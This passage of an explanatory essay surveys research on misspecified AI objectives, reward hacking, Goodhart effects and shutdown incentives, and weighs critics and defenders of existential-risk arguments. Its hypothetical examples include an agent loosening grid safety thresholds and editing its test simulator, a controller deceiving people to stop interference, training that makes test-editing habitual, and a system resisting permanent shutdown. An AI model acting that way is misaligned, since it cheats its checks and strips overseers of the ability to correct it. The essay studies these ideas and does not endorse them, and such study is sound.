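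That reassurance disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, which scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2 to people. Another cleans the attic every time and the bedroom one time in ten, which averages 1.1 on both measures. The second policy scores higher on the proxy but is worth less to people. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a system can choose among all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as people do, or if one of the two measures rates every policy the same. Ruling out policies with low proxy scores doesn't help, and neither does ruling out very random ones. But with a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a perfect copy.

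This theorem covers far more cases than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, but it proves much less about each. A proxy counts as hackable if it misorders a single pair of policies, even if their difference in value is tiny and no training process would ever encounter the pair. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackable proxies need not lead to hacking. They also note that no one had yet rigorously proved the claim that even slight misspecification could be catastrophic.

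People often reward the means to an end as if it were the end itself, as when a school that wants educated children rewards attendance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a simple environment to show that even slight confusion of this kind can make the optimised behaviour very poor by the true measure. The error in their example is one of weighting, so wrong weights, like omissions, can do serious damage.

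### Errors with heavy tails

A proxy can also include everything in principle and still measure it with error. In that case U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the true value and X is the error. Picking the restaurant with the highest rating is a mild form of optimisation. If ratings differ from true quality only by ordinary luck, the top restaurant will usually be good, though not as good as its rating. But if a few restaurants have bought thousands of fake reviews, they will fill the top of the list, and diners will learn almost nothing about the food from the highest rating.

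Statisticians describe the difference by the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, their probability falls at least exponentially. In a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly, so huge errors are less rare. Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero. An option with a score of 6 has an expected true value of 3, and raising the score to 10 raises the expected true value to 5. If the error instead has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, an extreme score almost always results from an extreme error, and the expected true value falls back to the average.

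*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what this means for a common way of training language models. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to raise its predicted score. To stop it from exploiting errors in the prediction, developers usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much its behaviour differs from that of the original model.

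With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty may not help. Suppose a model behaves as before, except that one answer in a million gets a score that is too high by a million. Its average score rises by about 1, though its behaviour has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, a policy can reach any average score while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true value is light-tailed, the model's true value is then no higher than the original's. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, the best policy's true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that true value has no upper bound.

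"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, since the optimised model merely ends up no better than the original. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when too much optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which applies.

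Kwa and colleagues also tested two fairly small open reward models. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text with exceptionally high scores, but the text they found was so improbable that the penalty for producing it even 1% of the time would have far exceeded the gain in score. This is mildly good news, but larger reward models or other sources of reward may behave differently.

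The reassuring half of the theory also assumes that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and finds the same broad division between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error. When the true goal is light-tailed, heavy-tailed error drives the goal's expected value to zero as the measure rises. With light-tailed error, the goal's expected value keeps growing, but its correlation with the measure still vanishes at the extreme, so the measure can stop being informative among the top candidates.

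### How much a safe objective must contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about human preferences a safe objective would need. They consider objectives that score only outcomes and that designers fix before the machine learns about its environment.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves, but the grid is closer to a serious blackout. People could forbid either trick once they knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many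 possible tricks to list.

Their main theorem sets a minimum for the number of bits of information about V that U must carry. The bound is a product:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ *p*) × D

*D* is roughly proportional to the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, so it is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. The quantity *p* is the highest chance that a capable machine could bring about any particular outcome it was asked for, averaged over the environments it might face. If *p* is small, naming one safe outcome isn't enough, because the machine will probably be unable to reach it. The objective then needs a list of about 1 ÷ *p* alternatives.

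In a simple case, one outcome in a million is safe, any given outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a billion, and people want a safe result at least half the time. D is then about 9 bits, and the objective needs at least 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. Computers routinely handle files of that size, though it would be a lot to write by hand. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the list has millions or billions of entries. Those quantities are illustrative, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

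The result depends even more on the assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. Under this assumption, a machine that has learned that flooding one town is bad cannot infer that flooding another is bad too. Learned objectives are useful because they generalise across such cases. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the required information would probably still be enormous, but this version still assumes that the value of one group carries no information about the value of another.

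It is also difficult to define what counts as a catastrophe. The paper sets its threshold partly by what a highly capable agent would bring about if it optimised a goal unrelated to human preferences. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues call this kind of definition problematic because whether it works depends on facts about what such an agent would do. A sceptic would dispute those facts.

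### Where the results fail

Theorem 1 requires that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the counted ones. This is false when the counted attributes depend on the omitted one. A farmer who maximises the wheat harvest over thirty years has to look after the soil, even if the objective doesn't mention soil. But this dependence protects the omitted attribute only as far as the proxy needs it. An egg producer has to keep hens alive and laying, but not comfortable. The protection also ends when a substitute appears. A climate system that needs engineers to maintain its capture machines has a reason to keep the engineers alive until robots can do the work.

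A correlation in past data is much weaker protection than such a dependence. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. Optimising the proxy can break the correlation and leave people worse off than the base policy did. For example, clicks may be a fair guide to how much readers like a newspaper's articles while editors write the headlines, but may stop being one after a program rewrites every headline to attract clicks.

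Stopping early can also avoid the harm. In the recommender example, V rises from 16 to 20 before it falls, so an optimiser that stopped near the peak would have done only good. Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in trained models. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' law. If some uninformed policies are better than others, then however few bits of information about human preferences the designers can supply, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation together beat doing nothing in particular. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that amount. And where people already have the best state, as with equal shares in the logarithmic example, any optimisation on the incomplete proxy makes them worse off.

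How designers limit the optimiser also matters. Kwa and colleagues showed that under heavy-tailed error, staying close to the original behaviour on average is not enough. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, the quantilizer. It chooses at random from, say, the top tenth of ordinary actions by proxy score instead of taking the highest-scoring one, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was before. If an ordinary person would cause a given disaster once in a billion tries, this machine would cause it at most once in a hundred million. But it is also unlikely to find plans that ordinary people would almost never think of, and finding such plans is much of the reason for wanting a very capable machine.

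A low-impact rule blocks this trade by telling the robot to leave the omitted attributes as they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot obeys, and if the proxy values the counted attributes correctly given the current level of everything else, then every gain in U is an equal gain in V (Proposition 2). But the rule forbids good trades as well as harmful ones. In the recommender example, it would hold diversity and well-being at 7, leaving no resources for more revenue or engagement, so V would stay at 16 and never reach 20. The robot would also have to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to avoid needing such a list by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain difficult.

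The most hopeful results concern objectives that people keep changing, but even these require some restriction on the robot. If it could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a negligible gain on the proxy, the only safe course would be to switch it off at once (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that lowers an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise the attributes included in the proxy.

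Theorem 3 implies that people should count the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, the ones where an extra unit of resource would currently do the most good. Then, whenever an efficient robot increases U near the current state, it also increases V. In the recommender, sensitivity is 1 ÷ 2*s*ᵢ, which at the start is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. People should therefore ask for revenue and engagement, as the careless designers did, but check again as the platform changes. If the robot raises one pair evenly and lowers the other pair evenly, all four sensitivities equal 0.1 when the attributes reach 5, and people should stop there, with V at 20.

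Under Proposition 4, people must check often enough that the distance the robot can move the world between two updates is smaller than the region in which Theorem 3 holds, so a robot that works twice as fast needs updates twice as often. If people also apply the low-impact rule and each time ask the robot to trade only between the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state (Proposition 5). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a related guarantee that optimising a proxy its method has repaired with feedback cannot leave people worse off than the reference policy did.

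Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees require people to know, at every update, how much each attribute matters, including the attributes they omitted. The recommender's designers left out community well-being because it is extremely hard to measure, yet Theorem 3 requires them to know its sensitivity. A decline that nobody can measure also won't prompt anyone to change the objective. The guarantees further assume that the robot accepts each new objective and switches off when told to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot must not hinder people from changing its objective, so their method avoids extremes only if the argument's fourth step, loss of correction, is false.

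## Would a system that understands people still pursue the wrong objective?

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no information that people value the attributes it depletes. The argument's third step, indifference, is the claim that a machine might deplete them even if it knew people valued them. Many of the best-known critics think the argument fails at this step.

### Does general intelligence bring values with it?

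Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as denying that a program could be smart enough to subvert human society "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for people. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains yet stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. One of his examples is a system that floods a town by keeping the water behind a dam at a set level.

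The dam example shows why understanding people may not stop a system from pursuing the wrong objective. Suppose that in a storm the controller can either open every gate, which keeps the water within 1 cm of the target but floods the town, or let the water rise by 20 cm, which spares the town. It correctly predicts both results, including how many people would drown and how angry the survivors would be. If its objective depends only on how close the water is to the target level, it still opens the gates.

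The townspeople's anger starts to matter if they can reach the controls, because they could then change the water level. The controller does better by opening the gates at night or telling everyone that the town is safe. Under a fixed objective, a machine that understands people well is better at preventing them from interfering.

Russell replies to Brooks that if the best plan for reaching the machine's goals causes problems for people, those problems involve things that people value but left out of the goals. The machine may be well aware of these problems, but they are "none of its concern". Russell and Brooks agree that the machine would understand, but disagree about whether understanding would change what it does.

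Pinker's own essay supports much the same reply to him. He dismisses the fear that clever machines would want to dominate people by arguing that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is different from wanting something. By the same argument, a smart system need not want the town to stay dry. He goes on to say that interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, which is surely right, but his first point gives no reason to expect that a system that understands those intentions will act on them.

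Russell's reply relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. Bostrom (2012) proposed it "with some caveats" in *The Superintelligent Will*. Russell traces the idea to David Hume and illustrates it with a self-driving car, which won't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver.

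The orthogonality thesis is fairly easy to defend because it concerns only what is possible. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for arguing for this possibility and then using it as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, describes the stronger assumption that a machine's final goal is a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would leave humanity alive.

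The complaint is fair, because nobody builds machines by drawing goals at random. The thesis does show that a machine can be very intelligent without being safe. But to show that a machine would actually be indifferent to people, one also has to examine whether the way people build it gives it any concern for them. Russell has an answer within the standard model, because there the machine's choices depend only on the objective that people gave it.

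Mitchell rejects the idea that a mind's objectives can be set independently of its intelligence. She argues that human intelligence can't easily be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. She suspects that some apparent defects of human thought make it general, because it evolved largely for life in groups. On her view, a machine would need common sense and social judgement to be generally intelligent, and these would temper how it pursued any objective.

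Mitchell cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons do elaborate calculations, but nobody can use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. Mitchell argues that a mind's abilities may not be separable, so we can't simply imagine human generality with a computer's speed and precision added.

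This is a claim about what engineers can build, so a thesis about what is possible in principle doesn't refute it. Mitchell admits she can't prove it. But Hofstadter's barrier has turned out to be easy to get round. People use a pocket calculator, and language models, which are unreliable at long sums without tools, run a program.

People can also have common sense without good values. Common sense is largely knowledge of what others take for granted, and a confidence trickster has plenty of it, which is how he knows what a pensioner will believe. Most people with good social judgement do care about others to some extent, which supports Mitchell's argument, but her argument holds only if common sense and good values are inseparable.

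### The maverick nanny

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) tried to show that the scenarios are logically incoherent. The nanny is a machine that is told to maximise human happiness and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore also discusses an older exchange between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky had imagined a network that learns happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smileys. Hibbard objected that a machine able to control the galaxy could tell a smiley from a face.

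According to Loosemore, these stories assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine acts on whatever it concludes and no evidence makes it doubt its reasoning. But a superintelligence would know that its concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities could be wrong, and that it had cut some searches short for lack of time. When the programmers protest that they never meant a drip, it ought to suspect that it has made a mistake.

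Whether the machine should take the programmers' protest as evidence of a mistake depends on the form of its objective. If the objective is the phrase "make people happy", the machine has to work out what the phrase means, and the protest is excellent evidence that it has got the meaning wrong. Loosemore is right about that machine. If the objective is instead a formula, such as the total dopamine in all human brains, the machine can doubt and recheck every belief it has and still correctly conclude that the dopamine drip raises the total. It can learn from the protest that people would prefer another formula, but their preference doesn't affect the score.

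Their disagreement about checking is similar. Loosemore proposes code that checks the machine's planned actions against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called something like this "an extremely good idea", but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because he sees no reason why a machine that has to check with the programmers before it acts would rewire them before asking.

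A system that must get its programmers' approval before doing anything wouldn't rewire their brains to obtain it, because the rewiring would itself need approval first. It might do so if its objective were to maximise the programmers' satisfaction. Makers would clearly want the approval rule, but they would then have to define approval so that the machine couldn't get it by choosing its words cleverly.

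Loosemore's more interesting argument is about design. The stories assume a machine that stores knowledge as symbols with clear meanings and has a separate module for maximising expected utility, but nobody had built a generally intelligent machine that way. He describes an alternative in which many simple units settle together into a state that satisfies as many weak constraints as possible. No single goal statement controls such a system, so an error in one can't ruin it. He points out that people, who then numbered about seven billion, were already intelligences of this kind.

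Loosemore judged the design question rather well. Today's language models are networks of simple units, most of which have no clear meaning on their own, so they look more like his alternative than like the logical machine. He was less convincing when he predicted that even a badly designed logical machine would notice its incoherence and rebuild itself to be safe. A machine that uses its current objective to choose its own modifications has no reason to become one that would refuse to administer the drip. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of the essay, predicts only that the machine would make itself "(probably) safer".

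### One notion of intelligence or two

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent machines would escape human control concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. People use their general intelligence to question their goals, so a machine with general intelligence could question its goals too. A machine without general intelligence may be no threat. AlphaGo, for example, beat the best human Go players but has no information about anything beyond the board.

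Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. Those who warn of the danger suppose that it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and can conclude that killing everyone would improve its chances, but that it never thinks "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and exclude the third. They compare a foot soldier, who solves the problem he is given, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war.

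The comparison doesn't quite show what they need. The general has widened her view enough to reconsider every battle, but her final goal is still to win the war.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a machine can question its goal and still keep it. His example is a paperclip maximiser that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can only compare the two goals by the standard of its present one, so it judges them by which would lead to more paperclips, and usually keeps the goal it has.

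He treats moral claims the same way. The Go machine can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means Go games won, the claim is false, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to accept it, as with any other false claim. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the machine may well accept the claim but behave as before, because its objective is still to win at Go.

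Häggström allows that goals can change. He imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises it a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser agrees because refusing would leave fewer paperclips, which is a worse outcome by its original goal.

Häggström's main concession is that his defence fails if moral realism is true (that is, there are objective moral truths), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn those truths, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He calls this combination a tall order, and philosophers dispute all three parts. He also admits that one of his earlier replies was somewhat circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström replied that a machine that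 did so was never really a paperclip maximiser. That reply assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what the critics doubt.

Even a machine that followed objective morality might not spare humanity, because that morality might require the greatest possible pleasure, and human brains are a poor use of matter for that purpose. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that a reflective machine's goals might drift towards one of a limited number of resting points, rather than a single morality. Its makers would then have to give it starting goals close to a good resting point.

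The argument from misspecified objectives depends less on this debate than the section title suggests. Müller and Cannon deny that anyone has a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, but they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do "very significant damage", and perhaps cause a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. An optimiser with a wrong objective needs wide knowledge of the world to be dangerous. It can be dangerous even if it can reflect on its goals, as long as it evaluates any new goal by the one it already has.

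### Asking in ordinary language

A stronger version of Pinker's remark about interpreting intentions is that engineers could design the machine to carry out requests as the speaker meant them. If a current language model is asked to plan a return to preindustrial carbon dioxide levels, its plan will include clean power, forests and carbon capture, and nobody has to add a rule against killing. A system that can interpret the request can infer the prohibitions on starvation, blackmail and the rest, which the makers of the imagined climate system had to think of one at a time.

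Before language models, when no program could follow a paragraph of ordinary prose, defenders of the argument had a good reply. Programmers also have to write "do what I mean" as code, and they have to do so while the machine is still too simple to understand them. By the time it understands what they meant, it is already acting on the code they wrote. It would know that its makers regret the code but would have no reason to replace it.

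In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, given a description of an outcome, could judge about as well as an ordinary person whether people would want it. Engineers could therefore consult something close to a usable statement of human values, in a system too weak to be dangerous. Barnett thought MIRI's best-known writers, who had stressed how hard human values are to specify, should conclude that this part of the problem was easier than they had expected. He didn't claim that MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about those values.

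Yudkowsky replied that getting a machine to predict a preference is different from getting it to pursue that preference, and that MIRI had always been talking about the second. He argues that the complexity of human values matters because it makes them harder to instil. In 2024 he added a note to his old essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, objecting that people were misreading it as a claim that machines wouldn't understand human values.

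The essay's central example is an imaginary device rather than an AI. The device, called the Outcome Pump, resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Someone uses it to get his mother out of a burning building but specifies only her distance from the centre, and an explosion throws her body clear. A better model has a Regret Button and avoids any future in which the user presses it. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him before he can press it, which satisfies the pump's condition.

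Part of the dispute is about what MIRI's older texts meant, which is for their writers to settle. Both sides agree that GPT-4 can judge ordinary outcomes well, and that judging outcomes well is different from caring about them. A harder question is whether a learned judge remains reliable when an optimiser searches for plans that the judge will approve.

Suppose the judge misrates one plan in 100,000, giving a terrible plan a higher mark than any good one. A system that picks the highest-rated of ten plans will come across such a plan about once in 10,000 tries. A system that searches ten million plans will come across about a hundred of them and will pick one, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases. Everyday experience of asking a chatbot for advice is mostly evidence about the ten-plan case.

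The judge might not have to be so accurate if the system's job is to follow instructions safely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this project has much more "error tolerance" than building a machine to pursue exactly the right values over the long run. Safety depends mostly on the system rejecting options for going rogue. A builder can stop and phone a client before knocking down a wall without sharing the client's taste. This seems right, and it considerably reduces what the system has to get right, because one disposition to stop and ask covers many preferences that nobody wrote down.

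The system must actually have that disposition, however, and a fluent answer is weak evidence that it does. A job applicant who answers every ethics question correctly in an interview has shown that she knows the answers, but her employer finds out how she treats people later, when she is under pressure to meet a target. Similarly, a language model's grasp of requests shows that it can represent what people want, which is an advance on anything available in 2014, but not that this representation controls what the model does when it has a task, a score and the means to act.

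### Objectives that nobody inserted

Russell's word "inserted" is open to challenge. Mitchell expected a machine's objectives to develop along with its intelligence, "as a result of being embedded in human society and culture". Language models partly fit that description, because their makers first train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made the technical version of this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He asked what reward actually does in reinforcement learning. In one basic method, after a network takes an action *a* in a situation *s*, the training program changes the network's weights, θ, by

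Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gave to the action, ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest, R is the reward, and α sets the size of the step. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time. The formula does not require the network to represent R or to try to increase it.

In Turner's example, someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations were active in the network at the time, which were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it has no particular reason to do so, because training never strengthened any computations about the button.

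If Turner is right, indifference no longer follows from the definition of the machine, as it almost does in the standard model. In his robot, U is part of the training program, and the network may have learned many kinds of concerns, perhaps including some for people. But his point depends on the design, since a chess engine that searches ahead for the moves with the highest estimated score does pursue its objective quite directly.

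Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how strongly such a system would pursue any goal. Perfect utility maximisation requires more computation than any physical machine can perform, so every real system with goals is what she calls a pseudo-agent. Her examples range from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

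Much useful work may need only the weak end of this range. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when in the hallway. Together these reflexes keep the house tidy, but the robot doesn't look for new ways to make it tidier. Similarly, a business system might make forecasts and strategic plans like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, and never consider rewiring customers' brains.

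Grace also doubts that the market will push machines towards the dangerous end. If strong maximisers do harm whenever their goals are slightly off, their owners will suffer smaller versions of that harm first and prefer something tamer. Many employers already prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But some of the harm falls on other people, so she expects owners to choose more agency than is good for society.

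Grace also argues that a learned goal might differ only slightly from human values. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could produce a future that people would find worthless. Grace replies that one could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose looks dreadful. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but programs that learn faces from photographs almost never do. Similarly, a system that learns human values from examples probably wouldn't leave out boredom, even though someone writing them down from memory might. People's values already differ, so a small error could fall within the ordinary human range.

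The comparison with faces is good but covers only one kind of task. A program that generates typical faces stays close to its examples. A search for the image that a face detector rates most highly often produces something unrecognisable as a face, because it moves beyond the kinds of images the detector learned from. A system that merely acts on learned values is like the generator, while a powerful optimiser is like the search. Grace also allows an exception for deception. If training produced a system that understood its situation and only pretended to have the intended goal, its real goal could be almost anything.

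AI Frontiers applies the argument about learning to language models. Because these models learned their abilities by imitating people, their goals should roughly resemble human goals, and in conversation they mostly seem to. The essay says it is hard to imagine GPT-5 counting a pile of paperclips over and over and consuming the world in the process. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) goes further and claims that stories about machines with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

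Salib and his co-author don't rest their conclusion on what people find hard to imagine, which is poor evidence. They point out that developers now train language models further by rewarding long chains of reasoning that end in verifiably correct answers. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and found strategies that look alien to people. If imitation made models behave more like people, this further training may reverse that effect.

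Training could quickly make a rare form of cheating common. Suppose a model has learned to program by imitating people, and its honest attempts at a set of tasks pass the tests only 10% of the time. People occasionally cheat by editing the tests, so the model does the same in one attempt in 10,000, and those attempts always pass. The developers keep the attempts that pass, retrain the model to imitate them, and repeat. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by ten. After four rounds the model cheats about half the time, and after six about 99% of the time.

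The example is unfair to real developers, who look for cheating and whose models get better at honest work. But it shows that a habit that is very rare in human data can become dominant once training selects for success, and real models have tampered with their tests.

If Turner is right that a network doesn't simply adopt its reward as its goal, then a perfect reward doesn't guarantee a perfect goal either. Suppose an assistant is rewarded when users approve of its reports. It might learn to find out the truth, or to write what its users would believe. Both goals lead to the same behaviour on every question that users can check, so nobody can tell from the training record which one it learned, but they lead to different behaviour on questions that nobody can check.

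Human-like goals wouldn't guarantee safety either. AI Frontiers points out that people have human goals and are still a danger to one another, partly because they compete for scarce resources. Such competition can cause harm even when no objective is wrong, so it is a separate problem from misspecification.

### When "specified" becomes "learned"

When an objective is learned rather than written, omissions come from situations missing from the training data instead of terms missing from a formula. The system extends what it learned to those situations in some way that nobody chose. People can at least read and criticise a formula in advance, but nobody can yet reliably read a large network's goals from its weights.

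Indifference changes more, because it becomes a matter of degree. The carbon dioxide example gives a rough estimate of how much concern for people would keep the system from killing everyone. In the version that added up each year's distance from the target, removing people improved the total by about 1,440 ppm-years. Suppose the system also subtracts a fixed penalty for each person it kills. With 8 billion people, a penalty of 1,440 ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.00000018 ppm-years per person, would cancel the gain. With any larger penalty, the system would leave humanity alive.

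So this scenario ends in extinction only if the machine is almost perfectly indifferent to people, and a system that learned from human writing could easily care more than that. But so little concern would not protect people from much else. At the same penalty, the deaths of 100,000 people would count for only 0.018 ppm-years, the same as being 1 ppm away from the target for a week, so the system would sacrifice a city to reach its goal slightly sooner.

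An objective without a limit, like the paperclip maker's, is also harder to restrain. A big enough gain in paperclips outweighs any penalty for each death, however large. Only an absolute refusal would restrain it, the kind people feel about murder, and safe instruction-following would require the same kind of refusal.

Russell's reply to Brooks is therefore correct for the machines he describes, which give no weight to anything outside a fixed objective. For a learned system, researchers have to find out how much weight it gives to human objections, and whether it still does so after training that rewards ignoring them. Tests can help, but a system that understands people well may also recognise when it is being tested.

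## Whether people could correct the system in time

If people can't stop a machine that gives too little weight to their objections, what would otherwise be a nuisance may become a catastrophe. Russell reports that "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common response he hears from AI researchers. Alan Turing had already raised the idea of cutting the power at strategic moments, but he didn't put much faith in it.

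Russell answers that a superintelligent machine will have thought of the off switch and taken steps against it. He compares the researchers' advice to telling someone to beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, had argued that machines won't have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that the machine doesn't need one, because staying on is an instrumental subgoal of whatever objective people give it.

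### How strong the reason to resist is

The carbon dioxide example shows roughly how strong this reason is. In the version that adds up each year's distance from the target, a system left running among people takes 49 years to reach the target, with a total of about 3,600 ppm-years. If people switch it off for good and capture stops, the concentration rises by 2 ppm a year instead, and the total over a century is about 24,700. By the system's measure, permanent shutdown adds about 21,000 ppm-years, while a week's pause for repairs adds about 5.

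Resisting also carries a risk for the system. Suppose it could secretly disable the switch before the week's pause, with a 1% chance that people find out and shut it down for good. Disabling the switch would save 5 ppm-years but carry an expected loss of 210, so the system accepts the pause. If people are about to shut it down for good anyway, it has almost nothing to lose by resisting. A system with the same objective throughout would therefore accept maintenance but resist permanent shutdown, so years of trouble-free maintenance would be poor evidence of how it would respond to a permanent shutdown.

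A machine can have a reason to avoid being switched off without acting on it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom moved fairly quickly from claiming that certain things would be useful for most goals to claiming that a machine would probably pursue them. J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

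Gallow then tests whether the claim holds for almost any goal. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent and perfectly rational agent whose desires nobody knows. He assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how much she would like it. The numbers are independent and have the same average. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them would keep her alive.

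When there are three or more actions and desires follow bell curves, Sia is slightly biased towards actions with more certain results. The best of several options usually has a very high value, and an uncertain action seldom does because its value is an average over many outcomes. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses the three actions with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. He doubts that this bias favours survival, since keeping a novel and disruptive machine running may leave more to chance than shutting it down.

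Sequences of choices produce stronger biases. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a later one. If there are ten prizes, today's is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits the other nine. In general, she tends to keep her options open, which seems to give her a reason to avoid shutdown.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards self-preservation. Suppose a safe option ends the game, while anyone who survives Russian roulette gets another turn. Sia will probably play roulette, because it can lead to more choices. The option that leads to more choices can therefore be the more dangerous one, but in this example that is only because no choices follow the safe option. For a machine in the middle of a long job, staying on usually keeps more options open than shutting down does.

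The bias that Gallow finds most plausible is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and could first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever outcome she likes better. If she changes them, she gets *a*, even if she now prefers *b*. She is comparing the better of two random numbers with a single random number, so if all three come from the same distribution, she prefers to keep her desires two times in three. With nine outcomes instead of two, she would prefer to keep them nine times in ten.

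Gallow accepts that Sia may therefore be unlikely to let people shut her down in order to change her desires. This is a large concession, because people would stop a machine with the wrong objective mainly to change that objective. He still rejects Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome, because one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't at all likely to say either.

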